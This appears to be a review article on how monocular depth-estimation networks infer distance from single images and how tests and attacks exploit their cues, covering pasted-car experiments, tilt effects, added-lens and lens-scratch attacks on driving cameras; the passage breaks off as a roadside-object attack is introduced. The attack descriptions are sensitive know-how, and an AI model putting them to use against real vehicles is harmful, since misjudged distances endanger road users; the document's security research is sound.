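# How Constructed Images and Scenes Exploit the Depth Cues Used by Machine Vision

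## How a single picture suggests depth, and what each cue assumes

Monocular depth estimation predicts how far each visible surface in a single photograph is from the camera. A program takes an ordinary colour image and returns a depth map, an image whose pixel values are the estimated distances. The method is attractive because a single camera is cheaper and simpler to fit than a laser scanner or a calibrated pair of cameras. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its uses, including robot navigation, autonomous driving, surgical endoscopy and blurring the backgrounds of portrait photographs.

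A photograph does not record distances, so a program has to infer them from features such as converging lines, shading or one object hiding another. Each of these features, called depth cues, indicates depth only if some assumption about the scene, the light or the camera is true. Anyone who makes that assumption false can produce a picture that suggests the wrong depth. Scientists make such pictures to find out how a model works, painters to amuse passers-by, and security researchers to see whether a vehicle could be misled.

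### One image, many scenes

In a pinhole camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a small hole to an image plane behind it. Betke's (2024) lecture slides on image computing give the resulting equation as X/Z = x/f, or x = fX/Z. Here X is the point's horizontal or vertical distance from the camera's axis, Z is its depth, f is the focal length (the distance from the hole to the image plane), and x is where the point lands in the image.

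In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 20 metres away is 1,000 × 1.5 / 20 = 75 pixels tall. A toy car 15 centimetres tall and 2 metres away is also 75 pixels tall, and so is a six-metre-tall picture of a car on a wall 80 metres away. Multiplying every length in a scene, including the distance to the camera, by the same number leaves the image unchanged.

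A single photograph leaves shape ambiguous as well as overall size. Each pixel fixes only the direction of a ray from the camera, and the surface that sent the light could be anywhere along that ray. Because this distance can vary independently at each pixel, infinitely many shapes fit the same photograph, including a flat sheet. In the paper on *Make3D*, an early system for building 3D models from single photographs, Saxena, Sun and Ng concede that recovering depth from one image is strictly impossible, because the image might show a painting.

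Researchers therefore distinguish metric from relative depth estimation. Metric depth estimation means estimating distances in metres. Relative depth estimation leaves the overall scale open, and often an added constant as well. When both are open and D is a correct answer, so is αD + β for any positive α and any β. Suppose three posts stand 2, 4 and 10 metres away. A relative model may return 1, 2 and 5, or, if it also leaves the constant open, 2, 3 and 6. Both answers give the right order, and in both the second gap is three times the first, but the second answer no longer puts the far post at five times the distance of the near one. A relative depth map can be good enough for blurring a background but useless for deciding when to brake, which depends on the actual distance.

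### Four cues and their conditions

Perspective is the projection equation applied to many points at once. Two rails 1.5 metres apart, seen through the same 1,000-pixel camera, lie 150 pixels apart in the image at a distance of 10 metres, 15 pixels apart at 100 metres and 1.5 pixels apart at a kilometre, converging towards a vanishing point. The vanishing points of all directions along level ground form the horizon, and things standing on that ground appear closer to the horizon the further away they are. In *Single View Metrology*, Criminisi, Reid and Zisserman showed that the vanishing line of one reference plane and a single vanishing point for a direction not parallel to the plane are enough to compare parallel lengths, without knowing the focal length or where the camera stood.

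All of that assumes the lines are parallel in the world. Two strips of tape that converge on a floor can make the same image as longer parallel strips running into the distance. Converting a position in the picture into a distance also requires level ground and a known camera height and tilt. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) attaches these conditions to any estimate based on where an object touches the road. Familiar objects can supply the missing scale. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a person 50 pixels tall, who is "likely about twice as far" as one 100 pixels tall. The estimate is uncertain because the smaller figure could be a child.

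Shading works as a depth cue because a matte surface looks brighter the more squarely it faces the light. The textbook chapter *Learning to Estimate Depth from a Single Image* names three quantities that determine this brightness: the albedo, or share of light that the surface reflects; the strength of the light; and the angle between the light and the surface normal, the direction pointing straight out of the surface. For an ideally matte surface, brightness is the albedo times the strength of the light times the cosine of that angle. A sheet that reflects 80 per cent of the light and is turned 60 degrees away from the lamp sends back 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of it. A darker sheet that reflects 40 per cent and faces the lamp directly also sends back 0.4, so the two sheets appear the same grey in a photograph.

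Reading slope from brightness therefore requires even paint and a known light. Van Dijk and de Croon note that people often assume that light comes from above, and that shading usually indicates how depth changes within a surface, not how far the surface is from others. If the paint and light are both unknown, a shallow relief can have exactly the same shading as a deep one (the bas-relief ambiguity).

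Foreshortening is the compression of a slanted surface in the image, along the direction of its slant. A round plate seen at an angle appears as an ellipse, and the ellipse's proportions give the slant, provided the plate is round. An ellipse printed on a flat surface can therefore be mistaken for a slanted circle. Bricks, tiles and cobbles are foreshortened too, and they also look smaller and more crowded with distance, an effect vision scientists call a texture gradient. Inferring slant from texture requires assuming that the elements have the same shape and size and are evenly spread. Saxena and colleagues note that the classical methods for shape from texture and shape from shading are hard to apply where colour and texture are not fairly uniform.

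Occlusion occurs when one surface hides part or all of another behind it. If the outline of a house breaks off at a lamp post and resumes on the other side, the house presumably continues behind the post. This gives only the order of the two in depth, so the post may stand one metre from the wall or thirty. The cue relies on surfaces being opaque, which excludes glass and mirrors, and on the alignment not being a coincidence. The house could have a slot shaped like a lamp post, which a more distant post happens to fill when seen from this exact position.

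Photographs also contain depth cues such as blur away from the plane of focus and the haze that softens distant mountains, though van Dijk and de Croon point out that haze matters only over kilometres.

### Why the assumptions usually hold

None of these conditions is guaranteed, yet people seldom misjudge the depth in a photograph. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the environment, which makes some of the infinitely many scenes that fit an image far more likely than others. Floors are built level, bricks are made alike, the sun and most lamps are overhead, and a camera bolted to a car stays at the same height.

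The slot shaped like a lamp post is also unlikely because it works only from an accidental viewpoint, a position from which things that are separate in the world line up in the image. A small step to the side would destroy the effect. Most viewpoints are generic, meaning that small movements leave the general appearance unchanged.

Freeman (1993), in *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception*, turned this intuition into a calculation. He starts from quantities that an observer does not need to know exactly, such as the viewpoint or the direction of the light, and asks over how wide a range of them each candidate scene would produce the image actually seen. The probability of a scene, given the image, is then proportional to a product of three terms:

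fidelity × prior probability × generic view

Fidelity measures how well the scene reproduces the image, and the prior measures how plausible the scene was beforehand. The generic-view term shrinks when a slight change in light or viewpoint would greatly alter the predicted image.

The main example is a shaded picture that people see either as a bump lit from the left or as a dimple lit from the right. Five computed shapes could account for the picture, namely the bump, the dimple and three shapes with ridges that must line up with the light. With equal priors, the bump and the dimple each get a relative probability of 1.0, and the three ridged shapes get between 0.23 and 0.30.

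In a second example, the odd explanation fits the picture better. A nearly flat surface under grazing light scores 0.98 for fidelity, against 0.61 for a more ordinary shape. But its generic-view term is 0.02, against 4.1, so the ordinary shape has the higher overall score when the two terms are multiplied, 2.5 against 0.02. This is the correct result, because Freeman made the picture by adding noise to a rendering of the ordinary shape. A single chosen example doesn't show how often the rule succeeds.

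The calculation also assumes that the viewpoint is random. This assumption fails when a pavement artist marks the spot where spectators should stand, or when someone arranges a scene knowing where the camera sits on a car. The coincidence is then no evidence against the strange scene, because somebody arranged it.

Some evidence suggests that learned models do worse from such positions even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Learning to Reconstruct Shapes from Unseen Classes* (2018), a model trained on chairs, cars and aeroplanes reconstructed the shapes of 100 tables, each from 200 directions spread over a sphere. Its errors were large for accidental views and smaller for generic ones. This fits Freeman's account, but an edge-on view also shows less of the table, so part of the error may come from missing information rather than a misplaced assumption.

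### How models acquire the cues

Early programs had such rules written into them. Current ones learn from examples, and the source of the examples matters for what follows.

The most direct method is supervised training on measured depth. In *Learning Depth from Single Monocular Images*, Saxena, Chung and Ng (2005) fitted a statistical model to photographs of forests, trees and buildings paired with true depth maps. Make3D, trained on laser scans, produced 3D models that its developers judged qualitatively correct for 64.9 per cent of 588 photographs from the internet. In 2014 Eigen and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network to output the depth map directly, and most later work builds on theirs. The network predicts depth, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the measured depth, and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss.

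Eigen's group also dealt with the scale problem inside the loss. Let d be the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the true depth at a pixel. For n pixels the loss is

(1/n) Σd² − (λ/n²)(Σd)²

If the network puts everything at twice its true distance, d equals ln 2 everywhere, and with λ = 1 the two terms cancel. The loss then penalizes only errors in proportion, not errors in overall scale. According to Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimation Based On Deep Learning*, Eigen's group set λ to 0.5, which halves the penalty that a scale error would receive with λ = 0.

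Measured depth is expensive and incomplete. In KITTI, the standard set of driving scenes, the laser measures depth at about 5 per cent of the pixels, and depth sensors commonly fail on windows and mirrors. Other methods train the network without measured depth, using stereo pairs. These are two photographs taken side by side, and a near point shifts more between them than a far one. The network takes one picture and predicts the shift at every pixel. A program uses those shifts to rebuild the other picture, and the difference in colour between the rebuilt picture and the real one is the loss.

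Training on video works similarly, except that a second network has to estimate how the camera moved between frames. According to the textbook chapter, moving objects spoil the comparison between frames, and a camera that only rotates on the spot provides no information about depth. Zhao and colleagues stress that the image pairs and video sequences are used only for training. The finished network gets a single image, with all its ambiguity about depth.

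None of these schemes gives the network explicit rules about horizons or lampposts. Training reinforces any regularity that predicts depth in the training pictures. If every picture comes from a camera at one height above a flat road, the network can come to depend on that height without anyone intending it.

Since about 2020, training sets have become much broader. Combining datasets was difficult because some record depth in metres, some with an unknown scale, and some as stereo shifts. MiDaS, a family of relative depth models, made it possible to train on all of them together by finding the best scale and added constant for each image before computing the loss. Depth Anything extended this approach to 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones for which other models supplied the depth. Its second version trained the labelling model only on computer-generated scenes, because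 their depth is exact. Depth foundation models like these are estimators trained on very large mixed datasets to handle any kind of picture. They commonly start from a general vision network such as DINOv2, which is then trained further on depth.

Experiments have only partly established which cues depth models learn. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO, which learns from images without depth labels, and found three main families of internal features that matter for depth: some respond to converging lines, some to soft shadows and shading, and some to abrupt changes in fine texture. DINO therefore has features that the classical cues can be built from before any depth training begins.

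*Cue3D* (2025) tested programs that build a 3D object from one image. Removing the shading consistently worsened their results, and so did replacing perspective with a projection in which distant parts do not shrink. Altering the texture while keeping the shading hardly affected the leading systems. The tests used single objects, so this ranking of cues may not hold for street scenes.

*Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2023) tested depth models on 23,800 rendered images of black cylinders on a white background, in which only relative size distinguished near from far. Three older models reached a mean accuracy of about 77 per cent. Training data made a large difference. One network did well when trained on indoor scenes but was among the worst when trained on KITTI. The percentages probably overstate the models' accuracy, because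 the test fits a scale and an added constant before scoring, and with only two objects in a picture, adjusting those two values can correct much of the error.

### What depth models achieve in 2026

Liu and colleagues ran about twenty models through the same test on ten datasets. A common score is the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best models exceed 98 per cent on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, and several also exceed it on KITTI. The best score on Sintel, which comes from an animated film, is about 78 per cent.

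Two features of this test matter for judging attacks. Liu and colleagues leave out ambiguous regions such as reflective surfaces, and they correct the scale and constant offset of every model's predictions before scoring, even for models meant to predict metres. A score of 98 per cent therefore measures how well a model recovers the shape of the scene, not whether it can tell if a car is 10 or 20 metres away.

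The unknown camera remains the hardest part of estimating metric depth. Liu and colleagues show two renderings of the same room, made with pinhole cameras that differ in position and field of view, that look nearly alike although the true distances differ. Some metric models, such as Metric3D, need to be given the focal length. Others, such as UniDepth and DepthPro, estimate the camera from the picture, which is more convenient for the user but means that a misleading picture can also cause errors in the camera estimate. The review lists sky, thin structures, object boundaries, and transparent or reflective surfaces among the unsolved cases. Models also seldom output an estimate of their uncertainty.

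### Tests, illusions and attacks

People construct misleading inputs for different purposes, and the purpose limits what a result can show.

A cue-conflict test sets one depth cue against another, or against the true scene, and records which the model's answer follows. Van Dijk and de Croon borrow the approach from research on human vision. They alter photographs and examine only the resulting depth maps, never optimising the input against the network. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models that take images and text and answer in text. The model must say which of two objects is closer. In the consistent condition, apparent size and height in the picture both agree with the true depth; in the conflict condition, a chosen cue indicates the opposite order. The experimenters measure size and position in the finished image and adjust each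 scene until the intended relation holds, because an object's shape can break the relation specified in the scene file.

*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) controls nine cues and adds pictures with none, which help to reveal when a model repeats a habitual answer instead of using the cues. Tests like these show what a model depends on, but not whether anything similar will occur on a road.

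An illusion in the everyday sense fools people too. A painted pit, seen from the right spot, sends nearly the same light to a camera as a real pit would. If a model predicts a hole there, its prediction follows reasonably from a false premise, and any observer limited to that one image could make the same mistake. People on the street can use both eyes and step aside, so a fair comparison with the model restricts them to the same single view.

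An optimised pattern comes from a different procedure. Someone starts with arbitrary colours on a patch, runs the model on a scene containing it, and computes how a small change to each pixel of the patch would shift the estimated depth. They then change the pixels accordingly and repeat the process many times. The result is an adversarial patch, which to a person usually looks like a gaudy print on a surface whose distance is obvious. The patch may work through perspective, shading or another cue, or it may exploit a peculiarity of one network's parameters, and only a further experiment can show which. The categories can overlap, as when someone uses optimisation to choose the position of an ordinary object that then misleads through perspective.

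Security researchers call an input an attack when it is built to make a model fail. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and look at the results. Many depth models are free to download, which makes white-box attacks on them realistic. To attack a carmaker's private network, the attacker may have to rely on transfer, which means optimising a pattern against an available model and hoping it also works on the private one.

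A digital attack edits the pixels of an image file. A physical attack places an object or a print where a camera will photograph it, and must work despite imperfect printing, changing light, and a range of distances and angles, so an attack that works digitally may fail physically. Even if a real photograph produces a wrong depth map, the vehicle may not brake or swerve, because it may also have radar, other cameras and earlier frames.

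## Perspective and the assumed camera: pasted cars and added lenses

A program with a single camera can use either where a car's wheels meet the road in the picture or how large the car looks to estimate its distance. Both methods follow from the projection equation, and both depend on facts the picture may not show, such as the camera's height or the car's real size. In 2019 van Dijk and de Croon tested which method some well-known depth networks had learned. Researchers later interfered with the camera itself, first with an extra lens and then with scratches.

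### Two ways to work out a distance

Suppose a camera looks straight ahead from a height of Y metres above flat ground. A point on the ground at depth Z lies Y metres below the camera's axis, so the projection equation places it y = fY/Z pixels below the horizon. Turning this round gives the distance:

Z = fY/y

For a car, y belongs to the ground-contact point, the place in the image where the object meets the ground. The other method uses apparent size. An object H metres tall appears h = fH/Z pixels tall, so

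Z = fH/h

A car's camera might plausibly have a focal length of 720 pixels and sit 1.65 metres above the road. In the image, a vehicle 20 metres away touches the road 720 × 1.65 / 20 = 59.4 pixels below the horizon. If the vehicle is 1.5 metres tall, it appears 54 pixels tall. At 60 metres, these values shrink to 19.8 and 18 pixels.

The contact-point formula works for any object, familiar or not, that stands on the ground. If the back of a trailer hangs 55 centimetres above the road and a program takes its lower edge for the contact point, the program will place the trailer at one and a half times its true distance. The ground must also be flat, and the program needs the right camera height. If the same program were moved to a van with its camera at 2.2 metres, it would place everything at three quarters of its true distance.

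Camera tilt causes a distance error that grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the camera tips down by about a third of a degree, the whole scene moves up by four pixels in the image. A program that still uses the old horizon row measures 55.4 pixels to the nearer car instead of 59.4, and calculates a distance of 21.4 metres instead of 20. For the car at 60 metres, it measures 15.8 pixels and calculates about 75 metres. Cars tip forward when they brake, so an uncorrected tilt would make obstacles seem further away while the driver or the program is trying to stop.

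The size formula avoids these problems, because a small tilt, a hill or a higher camera hardly changes how tall a car looks. But it requires knowing what the object is and how big such objects are. If a sports car 1.2 metres tall is 20 metres away and is taken for an ordinary car 1.5 metres tall, the formula gives a distance of 25 metres.

Both formulas contain the focal length, f. If someone doubles the focal length without updating the value in the program, every object in the image doubles in size and every contact point moves to twice its distance from the horizon, so both methods give half the true distance.

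### Cars pasted into street photographs

The two methods agree in ordinary photographs, so it is impossible to see which one a network uses. Van Dijk and de Croon separated the methods by cutting cars out of KITTI street images and pasting them into others. They labelled each cut-out with its lane and direction, and each street image with the places where a car could plausibly go, so that the edited images still looked like traffic.

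They then made three versions of each image, moving the pasted car to between one and three times its original distance in steps of 0.1. In the control version, both its size and position changed as they would in reality. In the second, only its position changed, and in the third, only its size. With the camera above, a car moved from 20 to 60 metres in the control version would be 18 pixels tall and touch the road 19.8 pixels below the horizon. If only its position changed, it would touch the road at that same point but stay 54 pixels tall. If only its size changed, it would shrink to 18 pixels but still touch the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon.

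Van Dijk and de Croon averaged the estimated depth over a flat part of the car's front or rear. Averaging over the whole car would have mixed its estimated length into the result, and that estimate may well depend on the car's apparent size even if the distance estimate does not.

They tested four networks. MonoDepth had learned from stereo pairs, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner from video, and Semodepth partly from measured depth. In the control version, three of them followed the intended distance closely, while LKVOLearner overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four still roughly tracked the distance, with Semodepth slightly underestimating it and the other three slightly overestimating it. When only the size changed, none of the four networks' distance estimates changed, even when a car shrank to a third of its size.

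Van Dijk and de Croon conclude that the networks ignore apparent size, which slightly overstates their own results. With position as the only cue, MonoDepth's estimates scattered more widely than in the control version, and their average drifted. Removing a consistent size therefore had some effect, even though size alone could not change the estimate.

The networks' answers can also be read as correct. A car shrunk to a third of its size, with its wheels in the old place, is an exact picture of a car a third as big at the old distance. Moving a full-sized car up towards the horizon gives an exact picture of a giant car far away. The networks' answers were right for toy and giant cars on flat ground. Those answers depend on assuming that the road and camera are fixed and the size of cars can vary. Most people would assume the opposite with something as familiar as a car.

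Research on human vision reviewed by van Dijk and de Croon suggests that people use both cues. In one experiment, the apparent size of cubes influenced how far away people judged them to be, even though nobody had told them the true size and they could also see the cubes' position. In another, people wearing prism glasses judged distance by the angle below their expected eye level rather than below the visible horizon. This somewhat resembles a network that estimates depth as if the horizon were in a particular row of the image.

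Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that this behavior is a general property that depends little on a network's design or training method, because four differently trained networks behaved alike. But all four come from the same line of work on driving scenes, where the camera sits at one height on a car and the road is nearly flat. Van Dijk and de Croon do not settle the cause, but they list too little variety in the training set as a likely one. Their other candidate is the convolutional design, which responds to a pattern the same way anywhere in the image but responds differently when the pattern changes size. This would explain why size is hard for a network to use. It fits less well with the networks' use of position, which should then be hard to use too.

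### What happens when the camera tilts

A network that relies on vertical position to estimate depth also needs the camera's tilt. It could infer the tilt from each image, for instance from the road's vanishing point, or assume a constant tilt, which nearly works in KITTI because the camera is bolted to the car.

To find out, van Dijk and de Croon had to work out where MonoDepth placed the horizon, which it does not output. They used disparity, the sideways shift between the two pictures of a stereo pair, which is inversely proportional to depth. By the contact-point formula, 1/Z equals y/(fY), so on a flat road disparity increases linearly with distance below the horizon in the image. They fitted a line to the road's disparity in MonoDepth's output and took the network's horizon to be the row where that line reached zero disparity, which means infinite distance.

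In unaltered KITTI images, the true horizon moves by about ten pixels either way as the car pitches and the road slopes. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth's estimated horizon moved by an average of 0.60 pixels for every pixel of true movement, with a correlation of 0.50 over 1,892 images. They had expected a slope of either 1, if MonoDepth corrected fully for the tilt, or 0, if it treated the camera as fixed.

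This slope could be too low because the true horizon came from laser measurements, and random errors in those would flatten the slope even for a perfect network. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore ran a second test that needed no laser. They cut seven strips from each image at heights from 30 pixels above the centre to 30 pixels below, which imitates a tilt of two to three degrees, and compared the network's horizon in each strip with its horizon in the central one. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers only MonoDepth, the slope rose to 0.71 and the correlation to 0.92. The conference version adds the other three networks. All four detected the shift but underestimated it.

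For the camera above, a slope of 0.60 means that a ten-pixel movement of the horizon leaves four pixels uncorrected, which is the error that turned 60 metres into 75. At a slope of 0.71, the horizon would have to move about 14 pixels to produce the same error. These figures are only illustrative, because the slopes describe the road surface and not individual cars. But van Dijk and de Croon also checked obstacles directly in the cropped images and found that the obstacles' estimated disparities shifted with the crop. Cropping doesn't change the distance between a car and the horizon in the image, so they infer that the networks use the car's row in the image more than its distance from the horizon.

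Roll, a sideways lean of the camera, has a similar effect. With a lean of five degrees, a car 200 pixels to one side of the centre moves up or down by about 17 pixels. Without correction, a car 20 metres away could appear to be 28 metres away. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped images at angles of up to ten degrees either way and measured the slope of the road in the resulting depth maps. Again, every network detected the roll but underestimated it.

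### The fridge that disappeared

The contact-point formula doesn't depend on what an object is, so a network that uses it should be able to estimate the distance to any object. But when Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into a street scene, MonoDepth mostly failed to detect them, and its depth map showed flat road where they stood.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this. MonoDepth detected triangles pasted into the road, one with a car's texture and one plain black, and placed them according to their lowest point. Colour also mattered little. When van Dijk and de Croon gave the KITTI images false colours but kept the pattern of light and dark, the share of pixels with an estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell only from 84.1 to 81.6 per cent. When they filled each object with the average colour of its class, which removed the light and dark inside it,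 the share fell to 69.1 per cent.

They then erased different parts of a car. MonoDepth still detected a whole car when they erased its interior and kept the outline. When they erased only the bottom edge, it detected two thin upright objects where the sides had been. They suspected that MonoDepth relied on the dark strip of shadow under a car, which appears in nearly every KITTI image with a car. To test this, they varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge on 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error, relative to a realistic car shape, below 10 per cent. Darkness mattered more than contrast, because a white edge did not work although it stood out about as much against the grey road.

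Finally, they painted a black shadow under the fridge and the dog, and MonoDepth detected both. It detected the fridge only up to the line between its two doors, apparently treating that line as the top edge.

This may be the most worrying of the 2019 results for a vehicle, because a tilt error changes an obstacle's estimated distance by some percentage, whereas a missing shadow can remove the obstacle from the depth map. The evidence is narrower, though, because these tests used only MonoDepth, and several relied on a few pictures judged by eye. Attackers have also targeted the dependence on the road around an object by printing patches for the road surface, as the section on optimised patterns describes.

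### An added lens

*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents LensAttack, which alters the camera rather than the scene. It places a second lens in front of the camera's own, so that objects appear larger or smaller than they would through the lens the software is designed for. It is a black-box attack because the optics do not depend on the network.

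The thin-lens equation describes what happens. If an object is at distance d from a lens of focal length F, its image forms at distance i, where

1/F = 1/d + 1/i

and the image is i/d times as large as the object, apart from a sign that shows whether it is upside down. A concave lens, which spreads light out, has a negative F. With a focal length of 20 centimetres and a car 9 metres away, the equation gives an upright image about 19.6 centimetres from the lens, on the same side as the car, and about 2 per cent of its size. The camera photographs this tiny car in place of the real one.

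The gap between the camera's own lens and the added one moves the camera back from the tiny nearby image of the car, which makes the car look smaller and hence further away. A wider gap increases the effect. If the lenses touched, the image would fill the same angle as the real car, and the car would look no further away. A convex lens bends the rays towards each other, and a camera that catches them before they meet sees an enlarged car that appears nearer. Zhou and colleagues predict the false distance by multiplying the true distance by the ratio of the magnification without the added lens to the magnification with it.

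They first simulated the effect by enlarging or shrinking all or part of KITTI images, without blur, and giving them to three networks: Monodepth2, Depth Hints and Lite-Mono. Enlarging a circle around a car threefold moved the car from 24.66 to 11.37 metres in Monodepth2's depth map. They calculated distortion from disparity, which more than doubled, so the reported figure for this case is over 100 per cent for all three networks. In metres, Monodepth2's estimate fell by 54 per cent. Shrinking had much less effect. A car reduced to 0.6 of its size moved only from 13.97 to 14.78 metres.

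Zhou and colleagues attribute these depth errors to the change in an object's apparent size. Their experiments can't establish this, because a lens also moves the contact point, where the object meets the ground in the image. When a lens covers the whole view, apparent size and the contact point's distance from the horizon change by the same factor, so a depth formula based on either one predicts the same error.

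A lens over part of the view does allow a rough comparison, assuming the circle was centred on the car and using the same camera and 1.5-metre car as above. Doubling the size of a car at 24.66 metres about its centre lowers its wheels from 48 to 70 pixels below the horizon. The contact-point formula then gives 17.0 metres and the size formula 12.3, while Monodepth2 estimated 17.29. For threefold enlargement, the formulas give 12.9 and 8.2 metres, and Monodepth2 estimated 11.37. For the shrunken car, they give 17.1 and 23.3 metres, and Monodepth2 estimated 14.78. The contact-point formula is closer each time, as the 2019 results would suggest, though Monodepth2 responded to shrinking even less than that formula predicts. The camera values are assumed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

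Zhou and colleagues then used real lenses with an iPhone and with a roof camera on a 2017 Chevrolet Bolt, placing a vehicle 6, 9 or 12 metres away. The following table shows Monodepth2's distance estimates in metres for the strongest concave lens at the widest gap.

| True distance | Predicted with lens | Roof camera, no lens | Roof camera, lens | iPhone, no lens | iPhone, lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
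| 6 | 8.78 | 6.50 | 5.13 | 6.89 | 6.89 |
| 9 | 13.19 | 8.60 | 10.56 | 9.94 | 13.62 |
| 12 | 17.60 | 11.67 | 12.26 | 12.67 | 16.73 |

The iPhone results at 9 and 12 metres are convincing. The estimated distance to the car rose by about four metres, close to the prediction, and at 12 metres it grew steadily as the gap widened. At 6 metres this lens had no effect on the iPhone estimate. On the roof camera it had little effect at 12 metres, and at 6 metres it made the car seem nearer when it should have seemed further away. Eight of the nine concave settings on the roof camera gave a shorter distance at 6 metres than no lens did.

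The headline figures, average error rates of 11.48 per cent for concave lenses and 29.84 per cent for convex ones, show none of this. These rates measure how far the network's estimate was from the predicted false distance, so a low rate is meant to indicate success. But several settings should barely change the distance, and in those an estimate that the lens hardly affects still gets a low error rate. With no lens, the same measure averages about 8 per cent. The convex average also leaves out the settings in which an object detector failed to find the car, which often had the largest errors. In one convex setting, the predicted distance was 1.74 metres and the estimate was 15.59.

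Blur probably explains much of this. An added lens changes the focus as well as the magnification, so part of the picture blurs, and with convex lenses that part contains the car. Blur also offers a defence. A longer paper, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), shows on a sample image that blur-detection methods can pick out the affected region. It describes combining the camera with laser, radar or ultrasonic sensors as one of the most effective countermeasures.

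The longer paper adds a search for the best focal length, done entirely on a computer with nine artificial levels of blur, and a driving simulation in CARLA, a free simulator. In the simulation, a car fails to stop behind a fire engine and hits it. Zhou and colleagues created the depth error by editing the simulator's true depth map where the lens would be, not by running a depth network. The crash therefore shows what a large depth error can do to a car that relies on the map, but it does not show whether a real lens would cause such an error.

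Their evidence on vehicles with several cameras is also weak. They put the lens on one of three cameras, stitched the three pictures into one and gave the result to Monodepth2, which still got the depth wrong. A vehicle that compared overlapping views would have information that is lost in stitching.

### Scratches that catch the light

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies damage that looks like ordinary wear and is less conspicuous than a lens on a bracket. A thin scratch on a camera's front cover is too close to the lens to appear as a line in the picture. But when a bright, compact light such as a headlamp or a glint of sun shines on it, the scratch scatters the light into a long, soft streak. The streak appears near the light source, so when the light comes from a vehicle, the streak follows that vehicle from frame to frame.

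He and colleagues had to search for scratches that worked for their attack, SLASH, whereas the error intended with LensAttack's added lens can be calculated from the optics before running a network. A program tried different scratch lines, drew the resulting streaks on driving images and kept whatever moved the target vehicle's estimated depth in the chosen direction. The program needed only the outputs of a depth model, and one scratch pattern had to work for a whole sequence of frames.

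They tested three depth models on front-camera images from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes. The largest shifts, both at night, were 32 per cent towards the camera for md4all and 36 per cent away from it for DCPI-Depth. The smallest was 5 per cent, for DCPI-Depth by day. Random scratches moved the average by at most 8 per cent, so most of the effect came from the search. On scenes and vehicles that the search had not used, between 24 and 92 per cent of the shift remained, provided the vehicle appeared at a similar distance and angle.

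The physical test is more careful than the one for LensAttack. He and colleagues stacked two cameras three centimetres apart, one behind a scratched cover and one behind a clean one, and recorded a car driving towards them. They had no laser measurements outdoors, so they used the clean camera's estimate as the reference. The largest shifts came at around 20 metres. In the strongest daytime case, md4all estimated the car's distance as about 26 metres from the scratched view and 20 from the clean one. With the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the estimates by an average of 0.1 per cent for md4all and 1.6 per cent for a 3D object detector, so the cover alone is unlikely to explain the larger shifts.

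Two clean cameras also differed at night, by 3.3 per cent for md4all and 5.7 per cent for the detector, probably because headlamps flare slightly differently in each. The measured shifts were well above this, but the smaller ones deserve some caution. He and colleagues have not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have them.

He and colleagues name boundaries, contrast, shading, highlights and the relation between an object and the ground as the depth cues that the streaks disturb. Their experiments show that a streak near a vehicle changes the vehicle's estimated depth, but they don't isolate the effect of any one cue. Moving a streak of constant length and brightness from a car's roof down to its wheels would test whether the point of contact with the ground matters. If newer models share MonoDepth's need for a dark lower edge, a streak across the wheels should change the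 estimate most, but it isn't safe to assume that they do.

When He and colleagues tested scratches designed for one depth model on another, MonoDepth2 and md4all mostly placed the vehicle nearer, while DCPI-Depth placed it further away. This counts against a simple geometric explanation, because if the scratches worked by faking a particular contact point or size, the models would probably err in the same direction. The attack seems to depend at least partly on the peculiarities of each model, as optimised patterns often do.

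A second camera did not help in the one case tested. After the cover over one half of a commercial stereo camera was scratched, the camera measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. A stereo camera finds depth by matching points between its two pictures, so this failure does not involve perspective or any other cue within a single image.

### Models trained on many cameras

The pasted-car results are seven years old and come from a kind of network that few researchers would start from today. The attacks on the camera also leave the evidence out of date. LensAttack's three target models were all trained on KITTI, and SLASH's depth models, though some are more recent, are not depth foundation models.

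There are good reasons to expect a difference. A training set that mixes phones, film cameras, drones and cars has no single camera height and no usual row for the horizon. A network that always assumed a camera height of 1.65 metres would do badly on most of it, so training should push it to read the tilt from the picture or rely more on familiar sizes. Neither van Dijk and de Croon nor the two lens-attack teams tested whether this happens. Researchers have made size and position conflict in tests of vision-language models, a different kind of system covered in a later section.

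The pasted-car test would need a small change for a relative depth model. Because the model's output has no fixed scale, one could compare the depth of the pasted car with that of the road at its wheels. A model that relies on position would give both the same depth even when the car is far too small, whereas one that relies on size would place the small car farther away than that road.

If an added lens enlarges the whole view by a quarter and nobody updates the focal length supplied to a metric model such as Metric3D, the geometry implies that the model should estimate distances a fifth too short, however varied its training was. UniDepth and DepthPro estimate the camera parameters from the image, so they could in principle detect the narrower view. A lens over only part of the picture is harder to correct for, because no single focal length is right for both the area inside the lens and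 the area outside it.

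## Perspective and nearby objects: the roadside object attack

In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) placed an ordinary object, such as a clump of grass, away from a tree in a street scene, which changed depth networks' estimates of the tree's distance. Unlike attacks that use lenses or scratches to interfere with the camera, this one altered neither the camera nor the tree.

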